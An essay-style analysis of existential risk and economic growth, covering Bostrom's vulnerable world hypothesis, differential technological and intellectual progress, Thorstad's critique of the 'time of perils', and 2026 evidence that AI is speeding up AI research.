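Stopping technological progress altogether would not eliminate state risk. If that risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

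A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, had the opposite intuition. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate should drop to near zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That seems right about weapons not yet invented but wrong about existing ones, since halting research would not remove any warheads.

People who expect most of the danger to come from one transition therefore see less reason to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the period before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself. That was a big reason he did not welcome faster computer hardware.

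### Risk per invention

Bostrom later developed the idea that inventing is itself dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

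Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics to keep the secret, but physicists elsewhere would soon rediscover it. The government might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

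Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which need not be an existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

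If each of fifty major inventions has a 1 percent chance of being a black ball, the chance that at least one is a black ball is about 39 percent. Working more slowly would postpone the danger but not reduce it. To reduce it, people would have to make fewer major inventions or have protection ready in advance.

But a black ball can also create a state risk. In Bostrom's example, the easy bomb remains dangerous every day until someone finds a defence, which may never happen. The hypothesis therefore involves state risks as well as transition risks, and two societies that make the same discovery may face very different total risks afterwards.

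A society's average wisdom matters little once a few people can each destroy a city, which also makes "wisdom" in the formula harder to interpret. Bostrom thinks that general protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention exists. That surveillance might count as institutional wisdom, but it could also help a government establish the permanent dystopia that Ord includes among existential catastrophes. Bostrom also counts ideologies and institutional designs among the inventions that could be this dangerous, so political and intellectual progress is not automatically safe either.

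### Wisdom that needs time

If people must build protections before a discovery, speed matters again, because some protections may take decades. Negotiators need time to trust each other, and voters to get used to a new idea. Suppose that in the bottom row of the table wisdom doubles every 20 years regardless of technology. If power then doubles every 20 years instead of every 40, the hazard rate stops falling and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example, in which safety improves only with the passage of time and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

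Brian Tomasik argued for this view of wisdom in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that also recommends ways to speed up reflection. He imagined people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. He thought that even though their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, these people would have made worse decisions than people who had centuries longer to improve their philosophy, politics and social norms. He compared this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

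The crystal analogy isn't evidence about societies. The medieval example is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that time produced the improvement. Between 1300 and today, people also became much richer, learned to read and acquired printed books. If medieval Europe had gone seven centuries without growth, it might have changed little.

Tomasik saw that the answer depends on how much wisdom a society gains with each step of growth. A richer world may well be more reflective, but it might have been even more reflective if it had grown that rich more slowly.

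The model can make this more exact. In the bottom row, suppose technological growth doubles in speed.

| Where the growth in wisdom comes from | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| All from technological growth | 6% | 3% |
| Half from growth, half from passing time | 6% | 6% |
| All from passing time | 6% | certain |

In the middle row, the faster growth adds exactly as much to wisdom's growth rate as to power's, so the hazard rate still halves every 40 years. In this model, faster growth reduces total risk only if growth by itself brings more wisdom than power. The passage of time can also make a society safer, but it doesn't change that rule. We can't tell from the historical record how much wisdom comes from growth and how much from time, since nearly every society that had centuries to reflect also grew during them.

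Tomasik had several doubts about slowing economic growth. Growth may increase trade, strengthen democracy and make people more concerned about the distant future. Conditions were fairly good when he wrote, and a long wait might include another cold war. A poorer country might also cut spending on risk analysis as a luxury. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that AI research might not slow down with the economy, and that if stagnation led to war, an arms race could speed up the research. But growth also allows more countries to afford dangerous weapons. Tomasik concluded that "the upshot is unclear", which seems right for growth as a whole.

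### Whether growth pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more confident that growth helps. In their main model, technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people do something about it, but it also makes them rich enough to do more. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x is the share of this that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by banning profitable but risky activities. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard rate responds to technology and to the share consumed.

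In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption the same therefore halves its hazard rate.

They call safety "a luxury" because richer people have more reason to buy it. Extra consumption is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In their illustration, each fourfold increase in consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. A rich society also has a better future to lose. At first people are so poor that they give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, they give up a growing share of their consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that increases and then decreases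 as countries get richer.

In the illustration, which begins in 1949, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in 2024, rises to just under 0.2 percent around 2050 and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever from 2024 onwards. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year but consumption by only 0.8 percent, because a growing share of the gains goes to safety. If society could jump ten years ahead in 2024, its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth in the future would also reduce risk now, since people would have more to protect.

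Several assumptions carry this result.

- The value of extra consumption must fall fast enough. If each doubling of consumption added as much well-being as the last, the hazard rate would fall too slowly and catastrophe would be certain.
- Safety must be affordable, which is why β has to exceed α. Otherwise people could keep the hazard rate down only by letting their consumption shrink towards nothing.
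- The risk must come mostly from the state of technology. If it comes from new experiments, faster growth may raise, lower or not affect the total.
- Society must choose the best balance between consumption and safety, at least eventually. It may care little about the distant future, but it must act as a single sensible planner.

The last assumption matters most here because it implies that humanity has much of the wisdom that Ord says it lacks. If the society in the illustration never gave up consumption for safety, its hazard rate would rise by 2 percent a year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from the best even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates.

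A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* gives a reason to expect the failure to last. Countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they may keep fearing it however rich they become. In that case, they could spend their wealth on a larger arms race as easily as on more safety.

The result is more robust against transition risk than one might expect. One safety measure can sometimes cover several risky experiments happening at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, protects against every laboratory in a city, so it is worth paying more for when more laboratories are busy. Protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately doesn't have this advantage.

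In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, people don't have to choose between consumption and safety. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the rate may be finite if doing more experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one against delaying a particular technology, since their main results concern speeding up everything together.

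### Whether the time of perils ends

Sagan thought that a civilization might pass through a "time of perils" and then be fairly safe. The hypothesis that humanity is in such a period now is important because a high risk that never falls leaves very little future to protect. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows this with a simple sum. Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that the risk of extinction is always r per century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, two centuries (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

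v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the expected value of the future would be five centuries' worth. At 0.1 percent per century, it would be 999 centuries' worth. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the first figure only to six, because the same risk would return in the next century.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value because of all the people who might live later. That claim depends on the risk falling soon and very far. His argument doesn't show that the risk is low or that people should ignore it. A one-in-six chance of catastrophe within a century would be terrible for people alive today, even if nobody else ever lived.

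Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the time of perils and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. By Thorstad's figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying every day. It makes sense for that person to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

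A critical reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Such uncertainty helps Thorstad's opponents a good deal. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a one-in-six risk of extinction per century will continue forever, and a 10 percent chance that it will last for two centuries and then fall to 0.1 percent per century. The expected value of the future is then about 74 centuries, compared with five if the higher risk were certain to continue. His opponents therefore need some reason to give the time of perils even a 10 percent chance of ending, but they don't have to show that it will probably end.

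Thorstad considers several possible reasons. He calls an early version of the growth argument, from a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner, one of the best. But he objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger when most of the risk comes from technology, a problem the later model avoids. He also objects that countries prefer to leave the cost of safety to each other, which the later model doesn't solve. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), he also considers settling other planets. This would protect people mainly against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk.

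Sagan and Ord expect existential risk to fall because humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this reason "thin on details" because they don't explain why wisdom should increase dramatically or how the increase would cut the risk more than a hundredfold. He accepts that institutions could make governments more patient, for instance by giving future generations a representative, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. He also argues that a country with 5 percent of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival, so uniting it with the rest of the world could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to its government.

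That underestimates what unity could do, since some of the danger exists only because countries are rivals. If one government ran both countries in an arms race, it would have no reason to build the weapon, so the risk from that race could fall to nearly nothing even if nobody cared more about survival than before.

The fall in risk can also be gradual. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18 percent a year. If wisdom outgrew power as it does in the bottom row of the first table, the risk would halve every 40 years and reach about 0.1 percent per century in roughly 300 years. The total risk over all future time would be about 10 percent.

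This calculation shows what a hopeful person needs to believe but doesn't support that belief. The second step of the wisdom gap argument is that wisdom is growing more slowly than power. If that is true and nothing changes, the time of perils will not end in safety. Those who accept the argument and still expect a vast future are relying on people to deliberately make wisdom grow faster than power.

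## Differential intellectual progress from Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom (2002) had proposed a way to do something like this, though at first only for technology. *Existential Risks* argued that a ban on a dangerous technology will rarely be fully effective if the technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-damaging chemicals can still save the ozone layer, but a ban on microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild would have to work every time, because a single breach could destroy the biosphere.

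Bostrom thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies", and called this differential technological development. In biology, it would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

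Technologies have sometimes arrived in a harmful order. Sandberg says in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented many of the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived.

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected superintelligence to give good advice on policy and to help defenders catch up quickly with hostile nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that few people today would put superintelligence on such a list. He wonders whether people classify technologies by whichever danger is most talked about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

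### From inventions to ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened Bostrom's idea in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research. They worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They argued that a good outcome depended on solving problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone built a powerful AI. For example, engineers might know how to make a machine pursue any goal without knowing how it should weigh one person's wishes against another's, and they could not learn this by building a faster computer.

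Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". By this definition, a philosopher can contribute to safety as directly as a vaccine designer.

In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik went further. He recommended liberal-arts education (combined with the hard sciences, which he thought cleared up some philosophical confusion), exposing scientists and voters to unfamiliar points of view, and studying how rival countries could cooperate on AI. He guessed that a dollar spent directly on the philosophy of AI, as at MIRI, did more good than one spent on reflection in general. But he doubted the difference was vast, since people who think more broadly are more likely to notice the next important problem. He also applied his advice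 to small decisions. If a cousin were choosing between electrical engineering and physics with philosophy, Tomasik would favor the second slightly more than he otherwise would have.

Tomasik argued that a more reflective world would usually be better for people with almost any values, because they would have time to find compromises. He gave an exception that applies to his own values. He cares most about reducing suffering, and he suspects that shelters for surviving a near-extinction would allow humanity to spread suffering into space. Suppose that the amount of work on shelters depends on the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. If education turns 10 supporters and 1 opponent into 1,000 and 100, both groups grow a hundredfold, but the difference grows from 9 to 900. More work then goes into shelters, which is the opposite of what the opponents want.

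### Which technology should come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom paid more attention to the order in which particular technologies arrive. He still saw a reason for superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he now also saw a good reason for superintelligence to come later.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these reasons conflict. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it might cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent, which would raise the overall chance of survival to 79 percent. But if waiting for superintelligence gave researchers time to halve its risk, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be higher, at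 81 percent. The case for putting superintelligence first also assumes that it would help defenders, but Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more.

Bostrom also considered cognitive enhancement, such as drugs or genetic selection to make people cleverer. Betz (2017), who mapped the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out an argument on each side. Cleverer people might build superintelligence sooner, but they might also be better at working out how to control it. Bostrom thought the second effect could well be larger, since a control method might have to work the first time. This is plausible, but much would depend on what the cleverest people chose to work on.

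Some attempts to change the order in which technologies arrive could backfire. One proposal was to speed up brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, because emulated people might inherit human values. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's doubts about this proposal. Research on emulation might first produce a brain-like AI without human values. Even if emulation came first, society might face a second dangerous transition when AI arrived.

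Betz also reconstructs an argument for starting early. The argument is that society will prepare for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that starts early, with cruder tools, will take longer to succeed and so leave more time to prepare. Tomasik replies that people can use this kind of reasoning to defend any speed. They can argue for slowing a technology down to allow time for reflection, or for speeding it up to frighten everyone while the danger is still manageable.

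### Ord's long reflection

Ord made differential progress part of a plan for humanity. In *The Precipice* he suggested that research funders give extra weight to protective technologies, which fits his call for as much talent in governing technology as in building it. Under the plan he described in his interview with Fitch, humanity should first reach "existential security", which means escaping the present risks and setting up lasting safeguards against new ones. It could then begin a "Long Reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, on what to do with its future.

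Ord imagined a voluntary public conversation, open to anyone. People would discuss, for instance, how to govern settlements on other planets, how far to alter their own bodies, and whether humanity should stay united or split into many civilizations. If it split, they would also discuss whether it needed a constitution to stop those civilizations from attacking each other.

This plan makes the bootstrapping problem easier, because people can make themselves safe before they agree on what a good future is. They only have to agree that extinction and permanent dystopia would be bad. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from making irreversible changes while everyone else was still thinking. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would take something like a world government. Such a government might not want to end the discussion, or to give up its powers afterward.

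People may also be unable to postpone these questions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that could replace human researchers would probably compress decades of intellectual and technological progress into years or months. People might then have to decide how far to alter human bodies long before humanity was safe, let alone wise.

### Sorting the terms

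By 2020 writers were using several of these terms interchangeably. Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed defining three of them so that each includes the one before it. Differential technological development covers inventions, differential intellectual progress also covers ideas and understanding, and differential progress covers any lasting change that affects risk, including changes in politics and attitudes. All three include slowing harmful changes as well as speeding up helpful ones.

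| Example | Narrowest term that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses | Differential technological development | It is a protective invention |
| Working out how an AI should weigh conflicting wishes | Differential intellectual progress | It adds understanding, not a new device |
| Persuading a country that already knows about democracy to adopt it | Differential progress | It mainly changes politics, if democracy does reduce risk |
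| Handing out bed nets against malaria | None | It saves lives but hardly affects catastrophic risk |
| Building a shield against nuclear missiles | Unclear | It might raise or lower the risk of war |

The democracy example is borderline, because a new democracy may need new ideas about, for example, how to draw its constituencies. Aird thinks Tomasik's essay is really about differential progress, since so much of it concerns attitudes and institutions. He also warns that differential progress is not always a good idea. For example, delaying a very slightly risky medicine that would help millions might reduce catastrophic risk and still be wrong.

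The missile shield fits badly for a different reason. It is plainly a technology, but people disagree about whether it is defensive. When President Reagan proposed one in the 1980s, many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Nielsen has noticed similar disagreements about devices that connect brains to computers, which some well-informed people tell him are obviously protective and others say are obviously dangerous.

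It is therefore fairly easy to classify a project as an invention, an idea or a political change, but much harder to judge whether it reduces risk, and the terms don't help with that judgment. Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide decisions about new technologies. He recommends that people with different backgrounds reassess each project regularly.

Sandberg is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks people can often foresee a danger from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But he also describes a striking failure of foresight. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no harm in publishing his work, and American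 engineers later used a translation to help design a stealth bomber.

### Knowledge that serves both sides

Even correct foresight may not help much if the same knowledge makes people both safer and more dangerous. Tomasik raised this objection against some of his own suggestions. Education produces engineers as well as philosophers. Forecasting tournaments might help a government notice a danger, but they might also help its army win an arms race. Nielsen adds that some research on making AI safe has plausibly sped up AI development.

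The strategy can still work, because a project only has to increase protection more than it increases danger. Suppose safety depends on the ratio of wisdom to power. If general education raises both by 10 percent, the ratio stays the same. If a different curriculum raises wisdom by 10 percent and power by 2 percent, the ratio improves by about 8 percent, even though people have become more powerful. Tomasik thought interdisciplinary teaching that included philosophy would probably have this kind of effect, but nobody has measured it.

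Sandberg advises choosing projects that act directly on a problem and have results people can check without first agreeing on their values. Better screening of DNA orders is a good example because testers can send in disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many the software catches. It would be much harder to find out whether a philosophy course had made a war less likely. Tomasik's version of differential progress covers more of what Ord means by wisdom than Bostrom's original does, but supporters will therefore find it harder to tell whether it is working.

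### When only the careful slow down

Tomasik also worried about what he called "selective reflectiveness", in which most of society slows down to think while the people pursuing rapid breakthroughs carry on as before. This would make reckless people more likely to achieve those breakthroughs first.

Suppose a careful team and a careless team are equally likely to develop a powerful technology first. The careful team has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and the careless team has a 25 percent chance, so the total risk is 15 percent. The careful team then slows down to do more safety work, which cuts its own risk to 2 percent but leaves it with only a 20 percent chance of winning. The total risk rises to about 20 percent. If both teams had slowed down by the same amount, and the careless team had cut its risk to 10 percent, the total would have fallen to 6 percent.

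Tomasik proposed spreading reflection across all countries and groups. Even if the United States slowed its technology and China did not, he thought the benefit of slower progress for the whole world would probably outweigh any harm from China's gaining influence. He also expected other countries to feel less pressure to keep up in military technology, because the United States tended to set the pace.

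The history of biological weapons gives this hope only partial support. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own in the following years. The United States did not suffer much for stopping, though, partly because it still had nuclear weapons. Restraint is more dangerous when the winner of a race could dominate everyone else.

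A more sweeping objection is that competition leaves nobody free to choose. Tomasik admitted that his advice sounded like a graduation speech and that much of the future is probably out of anyone's control. But he pointed out that politicians' personal decisions still make some difference, and that ideas affect what voters and donors want. The founders of the major religions changed history in ways that economic and military competition had not made inevitable.

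The record of bans suggests that people have more choice about some technologies than others. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective, but that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in a small space and have strong reasons to. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning easily because hardly anyone wanted it. When the US government restricted its funding for embryonic stem cell research, several states paid for the research themselves.

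Nielsen replies that a ban can be useful without being completely effective. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he is still better off with them. He also disputes Bostrom's assumption that some technologies are too profitable to stop. Public opposition can make a technology less profitable, he argues, and he thinks this may have delayed or prevented some kinds of nuclear power.

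Speeding up protective work does not require everyone to agree, which gives it a clear advantage over slowing down dangerous work. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful experiment is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. Now suppose ten funders are considering a useful safety project, and each has an 80 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one funds it is about 89 percent. Aird adds that people usually resist attempts to cut their funding or restrict what they can know, whereas fewer people oppose new money for safety.

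Markets will also supply some protection without any strategy. After several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the 1950s, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that this works when a danger is immediate and obvious to the customer. It works badly when the harm falls on other people or takes decades to appear, as would be the case with most of the risks that worry Ord. Protection against those risks depends much more on governments and donors.

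Slowing a technology down can also lead to deaths, since a medical breakthrough that arrives ten years late can't help someone who has five years to live. In a later analysis of when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom considers how delay affects the elderly, the sick and the poor, who may reasonably accept more risk for a chance of a much better life. He also warns that pauses could backfire in practice, for instance by driving development underground, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

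### What people have managed to speed up

Solar power is probably the best evidence that people can change how fast one technology develops relative to another. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total sales have doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs roughly a ninth of what it did. Governments that subsidized solar power when it was still expensive sped up these doublings, which made it competitive with fossil fuels sooner. Progress in other industries probably explains some of the fall in price, though. Bostrom also had little influence on the subsidies, since many of their early supporters were worried about running out of oil.

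Cryptographers have done something similar with more foresight, designing the defence before the attack was possible. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects messages and bank transfers. The US standards agency, NIST, began a competition for new methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, when quantum computers were still far too small to break existing encryption. The protection is incomplete, because organisations have to install it and spies can store messages now and decrypt them later.

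Regulation may have changed relative speeds on a much larger scale. Economic growth slowed in many rich countries after about 1970, and Nielsen suggests one cause was the rise of agencies that check new products for safety. Companies had introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs with very little oversight. However, the economist Robert Gordon attributes much of the slowdown to the fact that people can invent things like refrigeration and the internal combustion engine only once. Slower innovation would also have delayed some protective technologies, so it is hard to tell whether the balance improved.

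The evidence is least encouraging for the intellectual progress that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had become much more pessimistic about solving AI safety in time and would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Three months later Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg had worked. Many more people study AI safety now than in 2012, but far more also work on making AI more capable.

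In the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and described AI development as an unchecked race. He proposed that humanity not build AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, and build other kinds of AI instead. This is differential technological development in Bostrom's original sense, except that Aguirre wants to hold back the technology that Bostrom wanted to speed up in 2002.

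## Why AI is expected to widen the gap

In January 2026, Amodei asked whether humanity was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. The AI he had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At the top speed, a copy could do about eight years of thinking between a committee's monthly meetings. Amodei thought such AI might be only a year or two away, but that it could also take considerably longer.

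He was hopeful that humanity would come through. He wanted companies to take precautions voluntarily and governments to begin with limited rules, adding stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared. He argued that regulations often backfire, especially when a technology is changing quickly, and that extreme measures provoke a backlash. This is a reasonable plan if the evidence appears early enough for people to act on it before the danger arrives.

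There are four main reasons to fear that people won't have time to learn to use new technology wisely. AI may compress decades of research into a few years. It improves fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, which include a lot of mathematics but very little ethics. Competition between developers leaves everyone less time for reflection. And AI produces results that few people, and sometimes nobody, understand.

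### Decades of research in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real deliberations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course with only a day to decide.

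The same events would simply have happened sooner if human thought had also sped up tenfold, but people can't think ten times as fast, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine the century taking its usual hundred years, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology advances as it did, but people have a tenth of the time to decide what to do about it.

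They expect something like this because AI's share of research could grow very quickly. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because developers could run an equally good model for a tenth of the previous year's cost and had 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people, at that rate it would do a quarter as much as people a year later, and about six times as much as people the year after that.

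More research effort does not bring proportionally more results, because even a scientist with a thousand brilliant assistants has to wait for a drug trial to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments.

### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

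According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic's pace without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times its old pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

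Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption about the code is a large one.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, stated that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Yet in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News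 International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

These statements are compatible if the research is getting harder, since AI might be doing a large share of the work and only keeping the pace from falling. Google and Anthropic may also differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that, judging only by publicly released models, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included, so the public may learn of a change in pace some time after it begins.

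AI has probably sped up AI research at one leading company, Anthropic, but by far less than the tenfold needed to fit a century's progress into a decade. If every field sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a century's progress would take fifty years.

### Whether the acceleration can last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI progress could accelerate long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. He points out how much some versions of the idea assume. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A 1960 model extended world population growth in the same way and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

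Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect progress to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Chips run into physical limits such as overheating. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

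Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that the number of AI systems doing research could grow faster than the difficulty. For example, these systems might take 12 months to double the quality of their software, which then does the work of twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and 27 months.

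Forethought concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. In its model, this means progress would accelerate. Limited computing power for experiments and months-long training runs would slow it, but Forethought thinks researchers could plausibly work around both.

METR's findings support Forethought's position in the short run. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's index also began rising faster even though growth in training compute did not speed up, which fits poorly with the idea that progress needs ever more computing power to keep its pace. It is now hard to maintain, as Thorstad did, that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

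But Thorstad's main argument still stands. The hypothesis requires rapid growth to continue until AI is many times more capable than people, and one year of rapid growth can't show that it will. He made the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had generalised from the single example of Alan Turing and the early computer.

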